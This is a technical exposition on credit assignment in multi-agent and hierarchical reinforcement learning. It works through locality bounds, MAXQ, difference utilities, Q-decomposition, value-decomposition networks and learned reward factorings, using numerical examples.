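A common alternative is to put a price on the resource and let each process decide separately whether to pay. For example, a factory has three repair crews and two broken machines. Each repair needs two crews and is worth 10 points, so the factory can repair only one machine. At a price of 5 points per crew, a repair costs exactly what it is worth. The estimated total is 15 points, the value of all three crews at that price, although the factory can earn only 10.

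The estimate is too high because a price enforces the budget only on average, as if the factory could repair one and a half machines. The problem shrinks as the number of processes grows. With 301 crews and 200 broken machines, the estimate is 1,505 points, but the factory can earn only 1,500.

The price gives each process a local standard that includes what the others lose when it draws on the budget. This works only if the budget is the only link between the processes. If a badly repaired machine also shakes and damages its neighbour, the price of a crew does not include that damage.

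### Influence that fades with distance

In many networks, each part directly affects only the states of its neighbours. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems* (Qu, Wierman and Li, 2019) shows when a learner can ignore distant parts of such a network. Its examples include traffic signals, epidemics and users who share wireless access points.

They assume that each agent's next state depends only on its own action and the current states of itself and its neighbours. Each agent chooses its action based only on its own state and receives a bounded local reward, and the global reward is the average of the local ones. Let Qᵢ be agent *i*'s expected discounted reward from a given combination of all agents' states and actions. Under the exponential-decay condition, if two combinations have the same states and actions for every agent within κ links of agent *i*, their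 values of Qᵢ differ by at most cρ^(κ+1), where *c* is a constant and ρ is less than 1.

Discounting alone is enough to satisfy this condition. An influence travels one link per step, so an agent more than κ links away cannot affect agent *i*'s reward for the first κ steps. If rewards lie between 0 and *r*, everything after that is worth at most

rγ^(κ+1)/(1 − γ).

This bound holds however strong the links are, and the three-variable chain shows that it can't be improved without further assumptions. The power supply is two links from the machine, so for κ = 1 the bound is 0.81/0.1 = 8.1 points, which is exactly what the machine loses if the power supply has failed. *Causality Meets Locality* (2025) still relies on this version of the condition.

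However, the bound may shrink very slowly. With γ = 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, it drops below 0.1 only at 43 links, which on a line means tracking 87 agents. Qu and colleagues also give a faster rate for systems in which the effect of the starting state fades over time. If the probabilities for each agent's own state and action approach their long-run values at least as fast as c′μᵗ, the decay rate is γμ instead of γ. With μ = 0.5 and c′ = 1, the bound drops below 0.1 at four links, or nine agents on a line. Even so, nine agents with two states and two actions each have 262,144 state-action combinations.

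Qu and colleagues note that it was unclear whether the loss from earlier approximations in factored decision processes was small. Their own method is guaranteed to find policies close to a stationary point, where small changes to the policies have almost no effect on the global score. Such a point is not necessarily the best one.

A system that runs indefinitely may be judged by its average reward, with no discount, in which case distant influences do not fade automatically. *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward* (2020) extends the method to this case by requiring weak links. Each agent's own state and action can together shift the probabilities of its next state by some amount, and so can each neighbour's state. These amounts must add up to at most some ρ below 1. If an agent's own state and action can shift the probabilities by 0.4 and each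 of two neighbours by 0.2, then ρ is 0.8, and with rewards of at most 1, the bound drops below 0.1 at 17 links. The pump fails the test because its own state and the power supply can each shift the probabilities of its next state by 1, for a total of 2.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL*, added bounds for learning from limited experience. Their bound on the squared gradient, which measures how far the policies are from a stationary point, has one error term that shrinks with more data. A second term comes from ignoring everything beyond *k* links and shrinks only as *k* grows, in proportion to ρ^(2(k+1)). A third depends on how well the learner can represent values within the neighbourhood.

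In one experiment, a learner controlled a line of machines that could wear out and affect their neighbours. With 16 numbers to represent each machine's value function, the learner earned about 0.68 points per machine when it looked one link away, but only 0.39 when it looked three links away. With 32 numbers, it did about equally well at both distances. A larger neighbourhood reduces the error from ignoring distant parts, but it also gives the learner more to represent.

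Zhang and colleagues also show that a stationary point can be the worst possible policy. In one example, an agent pushes an object left or right along a track with three positions and earns a point whenever the object is at either end. The agent cannot see the object. It earns an average of 2/3 of a point per step if it pushes left half the time, and 10/13 if it pushes left a quarter of the time. The even split is the worst policy, but it is a stationary point because pushing left slightly more often helps at one end exactly as much as it hurts at the other. Better estimates of value would not help, because the agent cannot tell the two ends apart.

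As a remedy, they add a reward for random behaviour. A large enough reward removes the bad stationary points, but the agents then optimise a different score from the original. *Global Convergence of Localized Policy Iteration in Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) instead lets agents use information from several links away and bounds how far they fall short of the best centralised policy. The influence of distant agents may fade more slowly, at a polynomial rate, but the policies must also depend less on agents that are farther away.

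### Splitting a task into subtasks

A designer can also split a long task into stages. Dietterich took this approach when he returned to credit assignment after his work with Buchanan, in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*. A programmer divides a decision process into a hierarchy of subtasks, specifies when each one ends, and may add local rewards for ending well. The program then learns how to carry out the subtasks.

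MAXQ expresses the value of a choice within a subtask as the sum of the expected reward while the chosen action or smaller subtask runs and the expected reward from then until the current subtask ends. If a taxi is three moves from a passenger and loses 1 point per move, the first term might be −1 for its next move and the second −2 for the rest of the trip to the passenger. The taxi can choose a direction without using the passenger's destination.

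Ignoring irrelevant variables greatly reduces what the program has to learn. *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition* (Marthi, Russell and Andre, 2006) uses a taxi problem with a 6-by-6 grid and two passengers, which has 15,552 states. Navigation depends only on the taxi's position and destination, so it involves at most 36 × 36 = 1,296 combinations.

The trouble comes from what the sum leaves out. The full value of a choice is

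Q = Qᵣ + Q_c + Qₑ,

where the first two terms are those of MAXQ and Qₑ is the expected reward after the current subtask ends. MAXQ leads to a recursively optimal policy, in which each subtask is as good as possible by its own standard, given the policies of the smaller subtasks it uses. This may not be the best policy for the whole task.

For example, a taxi can serve one of two passengers, and either trip takes four moves in total. One passenger pays 10 points and wants to go to the centre. The other pays 12 and wants to go to a remote suburb. The next passenger will be two moves from the centre and eight from the suburb, and will pay the same fare in either case.

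| Passenger's destination | Value within the subtask | Cost of reaching the next passenger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 10 − 4 = 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Suburb | 12 − 4 = 8 | 8 | 0 |

The suburb scores 2 points higher on the subtask's own standard, although the centre is 4 points better overall. Marthi and colleagues found the same kind of mistake in their experiment, where the recursively optimal learner learned a slightly worse policy than the others because it too readily took generous passengers to remote places.

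This problem cannot arise if a subtask always ends in the same state, because the program's actions during the subtask then don't affect what happens afterwards. Dietterich thinks nobody had noticed the problem before because earlier work used subtasks with a single end state. Navigation in the simple taxi problem meets this condition, since the taxi always ends up at its goal with everything else unchanged. If the taxi uses fuel, the route affects how much is left, so navigation can end in different states.

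The programmer can correct the mistake with a local reward. Subtracting 6 points for ending in the suburb would reduce the value of that trip to 2 and make the centre the better choice. But the programmer must then know roughly how much each end state is worth, which is part of what the program was supposed to learn. The program can instead learn Qₑ directly, but that term covers all later rewards and may depend on almost every variable in the system.

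Marthi and colleagues avoid much of this work. Their program learns how likely each subtask is to end in each state, then combines these probabilities with the values the larger task already has for those states to get Qₑ. It needs to include only the variables that the subtask can affect and that matter to the larger task. For example, traffic elsewhere in the city may change future tolls, but if the taxi's choices do not affect that traffic, the tolls add the same amount to every option and cannot change the decision.

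This approach aims for hierarchical optimality, the best result that the programmer's hierarchy allows, but the hierarchy may rule out something better. The taxi program must deliver one passenger before choosing the next, so it can never learn to carry two passengers at once, however accurately it values the end of each trip.

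## Checking that better parts make a better whole

A taxi program that favours generous passengers scores well on each trip but worse over the whole day. Training every part only on the global score would avoid such conflicts, but it can make learning impractically slow.

### What local rewards save

Bagnell and Ng worked out how slow this is in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*. They consider *n* agents, such as a city's traffic lights. Each agent directly influences the states of only a few neighbours and earns a local reward between 0 and 1 at every step. The global reward is the average of the local rewards. A trial is one run of a fixed number of steps, such as one day of traffic.

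Their lower bound uses a very simple case. A trial has one step, and each agent chooses between two actions, of which the right one earns 1 and the wrong one 0. The learner sees only the average. However clever it is, there is some arrangement of right actions for which it needs at least

m ≥ (0.32n + log(1/4)) / log(n + 1)

trials to get within ε of the best average, for any ε below 0.05. The logarithms are natural.

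The proof works by counting the policies the learner could end up with. An average of *n* zeros and ones has only *n* + 1 possible values, so *m* trials can produce at most (n + 1)ᵐ different sequences of scores. A learner that makes no random choices always proposes the same policy after the same scores, so it has at most (n + 1)ᵐ policies to propose.

Suppose a coin toss decides which action is right for each agent. Any one policy will be right for about half the agents, and the chance that it is right for at least 90% of them is at most e^(−0.32n). The chance that at least one of the learner's possible policies is that good is therefore at most (n + 1)ᵐ e^(−0.32n), which stays below 1/4 until *m* reaches the bound. To cover learners that make random choices, Bagnell and Ng treat each string of random numbers as a separate learner without randomness.

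For 1,000 agents the bound is 46 trials, and for 100,000 it is about 2,800. The simple method of switching one agent at a time takes *n* + 1 trials. If the learner can see the local rewards, one trial is enough for any number of agents, because each agent's reward of 1 or 0 shows which action is right for that agent.

Noise makes the local problem only slightly harder. Suppose the right action earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and the wrong one with probability 0.2, and the reward is otherwise 0. A reward of 1 then counts as a vote for the action just tried, and a reward of 0 as a vote for the other, so each vote is right 80% of the time. After *m* trials, the majority is wrong for a given agent with probability at most e^(−0.18m). Fifty trials are enough to get all 400 agents right with 95% probability, and 89 trials are enough for 400,000. Every trial provides evidence about every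 agent, so adding agents matters only because it creates more chances for a majority to be wrong.

Bagnell and Ng prove a similar result for agents with changing states. With local rewards, the number of trials needed grows only in proportion to log *n*. Their learner explores, estimates how each agent's next state depends on its neighbours, and then picks the best policy for the estimated model. The result has several conditions:

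- The learner must know which agents are neighbours, and no neighbourhood may be larger than some fixed size *B*.
- Exploration must reach every combination of states in every neighbourhood often enough. If each agent has two equally likely states, a particular combination comes up one time in eight for three agents, but only about one time in a thousand for ten.
- The number of trials also grows with the length of a trial and with the number of agents that one agent can influence in that time.

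Finding the best policy for the estimated model may also take a great deal of computing, which the count of trials leaves out.

In a simulation of the noisy two-action problem, a learner that saw local rewards had a clear advantage over one that had to reconstruct them from the average. Bagnell and Ng also simulated a ring of computers that are more likely to fail when a neighbour has failed, with agents that decide which machines to reboot. Learning from the global reward took a number of examples roughly proportional to the number of agents, while learning from neighbourhood rewards took about the same number at every size, up to more than 100 agents. However, learning from neighbourhood rewards was not guaranteed to find the best joint policy.

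### An exact sum that misleads

Suppose *n* people use a road, and congestion reduces each person's benefit to 4 − *n* points. Anyone who stays off gets nothing, so the total is *n*(4 − *n*).

| Users | Each user receives | Total | Change in total when the last user joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | +3 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | +1 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −3 |

The third user gains a point by joining, but the other two lose a point each, so the total falls from 4 to 3. Although the local rewards add up exactly to the global reward, the third user lowers the global reward by maximizing its own.

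*Locality Matters* (2021) notes that the reward can always be written as an exact sum, since the designer can assign all of it to the first agent and zero to the rest. An additive standard also requires each term to depend on only one part. The road example doesn't meet this requirement, because each user's term depends on everyone else's choice.

Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, connect this problem with the tragedy of the commons, in which people who each pursue their own gain ruin a shared resource. They point out that the designer of an artificial system can choose the agents' rewards from scratch, whereas a government can only add taxes and penalties to what people already want.

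Designers often judge by intuition whether better parts will make a better whole. Dietterich (2006), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, describes a factory line of 12 machines, each of which can produce, undergo maintenance or stand idle. The line has 531,441 joint actions and about 10²⁵ states, too many for any of the methods he discusses. Splitting it into 12 problems gives each machine three actions and 10,000 states. For this split, the designers rewarded each machine for the items it produced, although the factory earns money only on finished goods. Dietterich did not know how much the factory lost as a result. He wrote that there was "essentially no analytical framework" for dividing a task among several agents, even though this had more practical applications than dividing a task within a single agent.

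### Alignment and learnability

A local standard gᵢ is aligned with the global standard G if, for any two states *z* and *z′* of the system that differ only in part *i*,

gᵢ(z) ≥ gᵢ(z′) exactly when G(z) ≥ G(z′).

So when only part *i* changes, its local standard rises exactly when the global one does. Agogino and Tumer call such a standard "factored". A user's own reward on the road fails this test, because a third user who joins the road raises their own reward but lowers the total.

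The global score is always aligned with itself, but it also responds to everything the other parts do. Learnability measures how sensitive a local standard is to its own part relative to all the others. Kim, Van Stralen and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Successor Features for Coordination in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, calculate learnability by dividing the average size of the change in the local standard gᵢ when part *i* makes a different move by the average size of the change when the other parts make different moves.

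The difference utility is aligned and often much easier to learn from. It is the global score minus the score the system would have had without the part:

Dᵢ(z) = G(z) − G(z without part i).

The second term does not depend on what part *i* does, so any change in part *i* changes Dᵢ and G by the same amount. The difference utility is therefore aligned.

On the road, a user's difference utility is n(4 − n) − (n − 1)(5 − n) = 5 − 2n, which gives the values in the last column of the table. The third user scores 3 − 4 = −1 and so should stay off.

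The subtraction helps most when the other parts are nearly independent of part *i*. Suppose the earlier score, which counts how many parts worked, is applied to 100 parts. The other 99 make the total vary with a standard deviation of about 5, which hides the single point that part *i* contributes. In the difference utility they cancel completely, so one run shows whether part *i* worked.

On a single road, the subtraction makes the signal noisier. As the number of other users rises from zero to two, the total with a given user on the road goes from 3 to 4 and back to 3, while that user's difference utility falls from 3 to 1 to −1. Agogino and Tumer claim higher learnability for many circumstances, especially large problems, but not for all, so learnability is worth checking in each system.

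Difference utilities also do not add up to the total. When three users share the road, each scores −1, for a sum of −3, although the total is 3. A score of −1 means that the total would rise by 1 if that user alone left the road. If all three left at once, the total would drop to 0.

### Scores that nobody can compute exactly

Calculating a difference utility requires the system's score without the part. A critic can get that score from a formula or by running the system again, as in a removal experiment. The score can be easy to find in a sequence of decisions. For the traveller who follows learners from square to square, Agogino and Tumer define removing a learner as ending the journey at its square. The learner's difference utility is then the sum of all rewards from that square onwards, which is also the credit it gets from Monte Carlo estimation, a standard method in reinforcement learning.

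A part that cannot observe the whole system can calculate both terms from what it does observe and treat everything else as absent. This truncated calculation is even easier to learn from, because it depends on fewer parts, but it may no longer be aligned. Suppose the third user can see only one of the two users already on the road. The truncated calculation gives 4 − 3 = +1, so the third user joins, and the real total falls by 1. The calculation is wrong because it omits the interaction with the unseen user.

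Agogino and Tumer suggest using the expected difference utility given what the part can observe. If the third user thinks an unseen person is also on the road with probability *p*, the expected value of joining is (1 − p) × 1 + p × (−1) = 1 − 2p, so joining is worthwhile only when *p* is below one half. If *p* is accurate, this standard is aligned with the expected total, but not with the total on every occasion. At *p* = 0.4, for example, the user joins and is wrong 40% of the time.

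Another version subtracts the average score over the part's own possible actions, with the other parts left as they are. That average does not depend on the action the part chose, so subtracting it preserves alignment. With two others on the road and an even chance of joining, the average is 3.5, so joining scores −0.5 and staying off scores +0.5. COMA uses this idea. According to Kim and colleagues, it needs a central program that can estimate the value of every joint action, which limits it in large systems. Their own method subtracts an estimate of how much of the global value comes from the other agents. It makes this estimate by learning which features of an agent's observations have little to do with that agent's contribution.

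### When two parts must change together

If scores are exact and parts change one at a time, every change that raises the score on an aligned local standard also raises the global score. A system that makes only such changes can never return to an earlier state, so if it has finitely many states, it must eventually stop at a combination that no single change can improve.

That combination may still be poor. Suppose two programs exchange files, and each can use an old or a new format. The pair scores 5 points if both use the old format, 8 if both use the new one, and 0 if the formats differ. If both start with the old format, switching either program alone lowers the score by 5. That program's difference utility also falls by 5, as does any other local standard that exactly matches changes in the global score. The local standards are accurate, but using them to improve one program at a time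 will not reach the 8 points.

In *Theory of Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert (2003) states the general result that, when the local standards are aligned with the global one, no part can improve its own standard exactly when no change to a single part can improve the global standard. Changing several parts together may still improve it. The designer has to test joint changes to find groups of parts that can improve the global standard together when none can alone, and then treat each group as a single part with one decision to make.

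### Adding up the values of actions

Local rewards can also inform a decision that is not divided among the parts. In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars (2003) build an agent from subagents, each with its own reward function. Each subagent supplies a Q-value for every possible action, rather than recommending one. The Q-value is the expected sum of the subagent's own future rewards after that action. A central arbitrator adds up the Q-values for each action and takes the action with the highest total.

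Whether this works depends on how the subagents learn. After each step, a subagent with local reward *r* adjusts its Q-value for the action just taken towards one of two targets. Two common learning algorithms differ in this target:

- Q-learning uses r + γ × the subagent's highest Q-value in the next state.
- Sarsa uses r + γ × its Q-value for the action that the arbitrator actually takes next.

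Russell and Zimdars found that local Sarsa leads to a globally optimal policy but local Q-learning does not. The local Q-learning target is computed as if the subagent will control the next action, but the arbitrator controls it. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls this mistake the "illusion of control", following Russell and Zimdars. If two subagents prefer different actions, the sum of their separate maximum values is higher than the total value of any single action.

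*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which the mistake keeps the agent from ever earning a reward. The agent can stay where it is for no reward or go to one of two goals, either of which ends the task. Suppose each of two subagents values a different goal at 10 points and the other goal at nothing, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Under local Q-learning, each subagent values staying at 0.9 × 10 = 9, because it expects to go to its own goal next. Staying therefore totals 18 and going to either goal totals 10, so the arbitrator always chooses to stay.

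With Sarsa, suppose the arbitrator currently goes to the first goal from this position. Staying for one step is then worth 9 to the first subagent and 0 to the second. The total of 9 is less than the 10 for going immediately, so the agent goes.

Local Sarsa works because every subagent evaluates the same policy. For a fixed policy, the expected total reward equals the sum of the subagents' expected rewards, so the arbitrator's total is the true value of each action under that policy. Laroche and colleagues prove that if every subagent sees the full state and uses the arbitrator's best next action, the local Sarsa updates add up exactly to a Q-learning update for the whole agent.

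The proof does not cover subagents that see only part of the state. The arbitrator's next action may depend on variables that a subagent cannot see, and the subagent's learning may then fail to converge. Smaller local states are one of the method's main attractions, and Russell and Zimdars report that they are possible in some cases, but the designer cannot assume that the optimality result still holds.

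Local Q-learning can still perform well. Laroche and colleagues report that it beat several standard methods in earlier work on a simplified version of the game *Ms. Pac-Man*. In their own experiments on the game, it became very unstable once they added noise. Subagents that evaluated the arbitrator's policy reached similar scores and were robust to the noise. Laroche and colleagues also prove that the agent cannot get stuck in this way if no action is worse for any subagent than losing a turn. Some scheduling problems meet this condition, but navigation does not, because a step towards one goal can be a step away from another.

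### Learning the terms from a team reward

Q-decomposition needs a reward for each subagent. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2018), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning Based On Team Reward*, start with only one reward for the whole team. They assume that the value of a joint action is approximately a sum,

Q_tot ≈ Q₁(h₁, a₁) + … + Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ),

where hᵢ is what agent *i* has observed and aᵢ is its action. During training, a program adds up the terms, compares the sum with a target based on the team reward, and passes the error back through the neural networks that produce the terms. No individual term has to be the value of any particular local reward.

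After training, each agent can choose the action with the highest value in its own term. Because the score is additive, these separate choices together match the one a central arbitrator would make, and the 2*e* guarantee limits the loss.

Sunehag and colleagues compared nine designs on seven two-player tasks in small mazes, where each agent could see only a few squares. The designs that split the value among agents outperformed both fully centralised learning and agents that learned separately from the team reward. Centralised learning often produced one "lazy" agent. Once one agent had learned something useful, the other's exploration interfered and lowered the team reward, so the other learned to do nothing. Agents that learned separately struggled because they received rewards for things their teammates had done out of sight.

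Separate choices do not require a sum. They require what researchers call the individual-global-max condition: the best joint action must consist of each agent's individually best action. QMIX, which Tabish Rashid and colleagues introduced in 2018, meets this condition by combining the individual values in a network whose output is monotone, meaning that

∂Q_tot / ∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent *i*.

Raising one agent's value then never lowers the total, so the highest individual values together give the highest total. A product of positive values qualifies, even though it is not a sum. The two programs that had to agree on a meeting day do not qualify, because each program's better choice depends on the other's.

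*ICMAPE* (2026) uses a monotone combination for agents that gather evidence together and must all stop at the same time. One agent cannot usefully stop alone, so the method adds the constraint that, when the agents stop, stopping must be the highest-valued action for each agent individually. This constraint handles one joint change that the designer knew about in advance.

The individual-global-max condition ensures that the agents' choices agree with the learned Q_tot. It does not ensure that the learned Q_tot is right.

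### A payoff that an additive fit misses

Suppose two agents, A and B, each choose one of three actions and share the following payoff.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| A2 | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| A3 | −12 | 0 | 0 |

The best joint action is A1 with B1, which earns 8 points. Suppose a learner tries all nine combinations equally often and uses least squares to fit a sum of one term for A and one for B. The fitted value of each cell is its row average plus its column average minus the overall average. The first row averages −5.33, the other two average −4, and the columns have the same averages. The overall average is −4.44.

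The fit therefore gives −6.2 for A1 with B1, −4.9 for the four cells where only one agent takes its first action, and −3.6 for the other four. This ranks the best combination last. The agents' choices match the fitted sum perfectly, so each agent avoids its first action and the pair earns 0 instead of 8.

The tests for additivity would have clearly shown that the payoff is not additive. The two main effects account for only about 1.5% of its variance. The four cells for the first two actions of each agent have an interaction of 8 + 12 + 12 + 0 = 32, so any additive approximation is off by at least 8 points in at least one of those cells. The guarantee therefore allows a loss of at least 16 points on a scale that spans 20.

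The result also depends on which combinations the learner tries. If B plays B1 with probability *p*, A1 earns 20p − 12 on average and A2 earns −12p, so A1 looks better only if *p* is above 3/8. Uniform exploration gives *p* = 1/3, which is slightly too low. As the agents act on what they have learned, they choose A1 and B1 less often, which makes both actions look even worse.

A monotone combination cannot fit these payoffs exactly either, because A1 is A's best action when B plays B1 and its worst otherwise. One approximate fit gives 8 to the best cell and −6 to all the others, which leads the agents to a payoff of 8. Another gives −8 to the first row and first column and 0 to the rest, which leads them to a payoff of 0.

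The first fit has the smaller squared error, 288 compared with 320, but training may not reach it. To move from the second fit to the first in small steps, the learner would have to pass through fits in which an agent's first action ties with another, and these have an error of at least 344. Early in training, the first actions look slightly worse on average, which favours the fit that leads to 0.

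One remedy is to give some joint actions more weight in the fit. Kim and colleagues describe a successor to QMIX that does this and underestimates values less. Another is to learn a value for every joint action, but ten agents with three actions each have 59,049 joint actions.

*Conditional Diffusion Model for Multi-Agent Dynamic Task Decomposition* (2025) divides the work into subtasks and combines the agents' values with a function that can be non-linear. It claims that the agents' separate choices will agree with the central policy. The supporting analysis approximates the value function near a maximum, where small changes in the actions have almost no effect, so it does not show that this maximum is the highest one.

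### Counting a reward only when an action can affect it

When local rewards are available, a designer can choose something between each agent's own reward and the total. *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (Le and Ta, January 2026) proposes counting another agent's rewards only from the moment an action could have affected them.

Their method uses a graph with a link from one agent to another if the first can influence the second's next state. The links may change as the agents move. For each action by agent *j*, the method finds the earliest step at which its influence could reach agent *i*, and leaves out all of *i*'s rewards before that step. If the graph is correct, leaving out these rewards removes only noise and introduces no error on average, because the action could not have changed them.

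Each agent learns from its own reward alone if the agents never influence one another, and from nearly the total reward if they are all linked. Between these extremes, Le and Ta's bound on the number of samples falls by a factor of N²/Γ, where *N* is the number of agents and Γ is the sum of every agent's discounted influence on every agent, including itself. For 1,000 agents on a line that each affect only their immediate neighbours, with a discount factor of 0.9, Γ is at most 19 per agent, or 19,000 in total, so the bound falls by a factor of about 53. This factor compares two upper bounds, so the actual saving in samples may be different.

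Le and Ta tested the method on a foraging game in which some tasks need several agents, using two standard learning algorithms.

| Algorithm | Own rewards | Total reward | Dependence graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| MAPPO | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

The scores are averages over the middle half of the results. The program learned the graph from data and did almost as well with it as with a graph that Le and Ta drew up from their knowledge of the game. In another task, where they supplied the graph, learning from the total worked well with a few agents but poorly with many, while the graph method did well at every team size.

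It brought no improvement on SMAClite, a simulated combat benchmark. Le and Ta assume that an agent's own state is enough to show which other agents can influence it, and they admit that this is often untrue. Their learned graph also covers only the influence of other agents' actions, so it can miss cases where another agent's state matters more.

Like the earlier methods for networks, this one is guaranteed only to get close to a stationary point. Under a further condition, no single agent can then improve the total more than slightly by changing its own policy. Two agents that have settled on 0 in the payoff table already satisfy this, since either one would lower the score to −12 if it alone switched to its first action.

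## Learning a factoring from data

Le and Ta could compare the graph their program learned with one they had drawn themselves. In many systems, a program has to propose the split because nobody can write it down. There may be too many variables, or the data may be raw images or network weights with no labels marking the boundaries between parts.

Finding terms whose sum matches the global reward isn't enough to learn a useful factoring. If the reward is *r*, then r = r + 0 and r = r/2 + r/2 both match it perfectly, however much data there is, and neither helps a critic.

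These empty splits are possible because each term may depend on everything, whereas each term of an additive standard depends on one part only. If two additive splits, g₁ + g₂ and h₁ + h₂, give the same total for every combination, then

g₁(x₁) − h₁(x₁) = h₂(x₂) − g₂(x₂).

The left side does not change with x₂ and the right side does not change with x₁, so both are constant. The two splits can therefore differ only by a constant moved from one term to the other, and moving it never changes which version of a part is better. Restrictions like this one give a learned split its meaning, and the methods below differ mainly in which restriction they use.

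### Learning which variables depend on which

In a factored decision process, a variable's parents are the few variables that directly affect its next value. Strehl, Diuk and Littman (2007) showed in *Efficient Structure Learning in Factored-State MDPs* how to learn the parents during ordinary reinforcement learning.

Two years later, Diuk, Li and Leffler (2009), in *The Adaptive k-Meteorologists Problem and Its Application to Structure Learning*, published a faster method called Met-Rmax. They compare the task to finding out which of *k* weather forecasters to trust. For each on-off variable and each action, the method works as follows:

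1. List every set of *D* variables that could be the parents. Each set is one forecaster.
2. For each set, use past experience to estimate how likely the variable is to be on at the next step, given the values of the variables in the set.
3. If all the remaining forecasters have enough data and nearly agree, use their prediction. Otherwise, mark the situation as unknown and observe what happens.
4. Whenever two forecasters clearly disagree, add up the squared errors of both. After enough disagreements, drop the one with the larger total.

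Squared errors work because they are lowest on average when a forecaster predicts the true probability. If that probability is *q* and a forecaster predicts *p*, the expected squared error is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term is the same for every forecaster, so the one with the right parents has the lowest error on average.

One of the experiments used a ring of eight machines. A running machine fails with probability 0.05 if both its neighbours are running, and each failed neighbour adds 0.3. Suppose a forecaster ignores the left neighbour, which is down half the time. While the right neighbour is running, this forecaster predicts 0.2, although the true probability is 0.05 or 0.35. The mistake adds only 0.15² = 0.0225 to the forecaster's average squared error, so it takes many observations to detect.

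The number of observations needed to choose among *k* forecasters is at most proportional to

(k/ε²) ln(k/δ),

where ε is the accuracy required and δ the acceptable probability of failure. The method of Strehl and colleagues has k² in place of the first *k*. In the ring, each machine has three parents (itself and its two neighbours), so *k* is 56. With 100 variables and three parents, *k* is 161,700, and with five parents it is about 75 million.

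The number of observations needed therefore depends heavily on *D*, the maximum number of parents, which someone has to supply. If *D* is too low, the list may not include the true parents. Diuk and colleagues prove that no method can choose among *k* arbitrary forecasters with fewer observations, apart from a constant factor. Parent sets are not arbitrary, because they overlap, so the proof may not rule out methods that need fewer observations.

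In the ring, Met-Rmax learned much faster than the older method but more slowly than a program that had the structure from the start. In a simulated stock market with six stocks, its results matched that program's within the margin of error. But for the stock market, Diuk and colleagues tuned the amount of data per forecaster to the smallest value that still led to an optimal policy. A designer facing a new system would not know the optimal policy.

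Chakraborty and Stone (2011), in *Structure Learning in Ergodic Factored MDPs without Knowledge of the Transition Function's In-Degree*, removed the need to know *D* in advance. Their method picks the smallest set of parents such that no larger set containing it predicts noticeably better. It has to check much larger sets as well as those with one extra variable, because two variables may be informative only together. For example, if a pump runs when exactly one of two switches is on, and the switches are set at random, neither switch alone helps predict whether the pump runs.

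In exchange, someone must supply a planning horizon long enough that any plan based on a model with a missing parent earns clearly less than the best possible return. Chakraborty and Stone argue that this is safer to guess than *D*, because overestimating the horizon increases the data needed only polynomially, while overestimating the number of parents increases it exponentially.

These methods learn the structure of the process, but the value function can still involve variables that the process links only indirectly, as in the example of the machine, pump and power supply. They also start from a list of variables, which a camera image does not provide.

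### Splitting a reward into components

In *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions*, Grimm and Singh (2019) look for components that add up to the original reward. The agent should be able to obtain each component without obtaining the others, and no component should be zero everywhere.

Let U(i, j) be the discounted amount of component *i* that an agent can expect to collect while following the best policy for component *j*. The two requirements become

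J_nontrivial = average of Σᵢ U(i, i)

J_independent = average of Σ U(i, j) over all pairs with i ≠ j,

where the averages are over starting states. The program maximises J_nontrivial − J_independent.

Suppose an agent can reach either of two goals worth 10 points each, but not both. Ignoring discounting, the possible splits score as follows.

| Split | J_nontrivial | J_independent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
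| One goal in each component | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Half of each goal in each component | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Both goals in the first component | 10 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 |

The last row has a range because the second component is always zero, so an agent pursuing it has no reason to prefer any behaviour. It may stay where it is or wander to a goal and collect the first component. Either way, both empty splits score lower than the useful one.

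A neural network divides the reward in each state into shares that sum to one, so the components add up to the full reward. As the program learns a policy for each component, it adjusts the shares to increase the difference. This involves running several policies from the same starting state, so the method needs an environment that can return to any chosen state, which is possible in a video game but usually not in a factory.

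Grimm and Singh first tried a five-by-five grid with a reward in each corner. With four components, the program gave each corner its own component. With two, it divided the grid into halves. But some runs went wrong early in training, and one put all four corners in the same component. A component that is zero everywhere may never recover, because its policy has no reward to learn from. Giving more weight to the weakest component made this much less common. The failed runs also scored visibly lower on the program's own objective, so Grimm and Singh ran each experiment four times and kept the best-scoring run.

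On three Atari games, the components mostly gave reward in different areas of the screen. The program also gave almost all of each reward to a single component, averaging between 0.94 and 0.995 on a scale where 0 is an even split and 1 gives everything to one component. It therefore avoided the r/2 + r/2 split, but a program could give each reward to a single component and still group the rewards badly.

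A stronger test is whether the components are useful for something else. Grimm and Singh had a new learner choose among the components' policies instead of the game's basic actions. In two of the games, it learned faster than a standard learner but reached a lower final score. When they changed the games so that only part of the screen gave rewards, it still learned faster in those two games and finished at about the same level as the standard learner. Results for the third game, *Pacman*, were less consistent.

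Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning*, avoided resetting the environment. Their program learns a probability distribution for the total future reward from each component, and combines these into a distribution for the whole. For example, if two independent components are each equally likely to bring 0 or 1 point, the total is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4.

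Real components are often dependent. If the two always occurred together, the total would be 0 or 2 with equal probability and never 1. Lin and colleagues accept the error from assuming independence because a version that modelled the dependence did much worse, which they attribute to a shortage of data.

Using distributions still allows empty splits, since any distribution is the sum of itself and a component that is always zero. The program therefore also finds the best action for each component and favours splits in which these actions lead to different distributions of the total.

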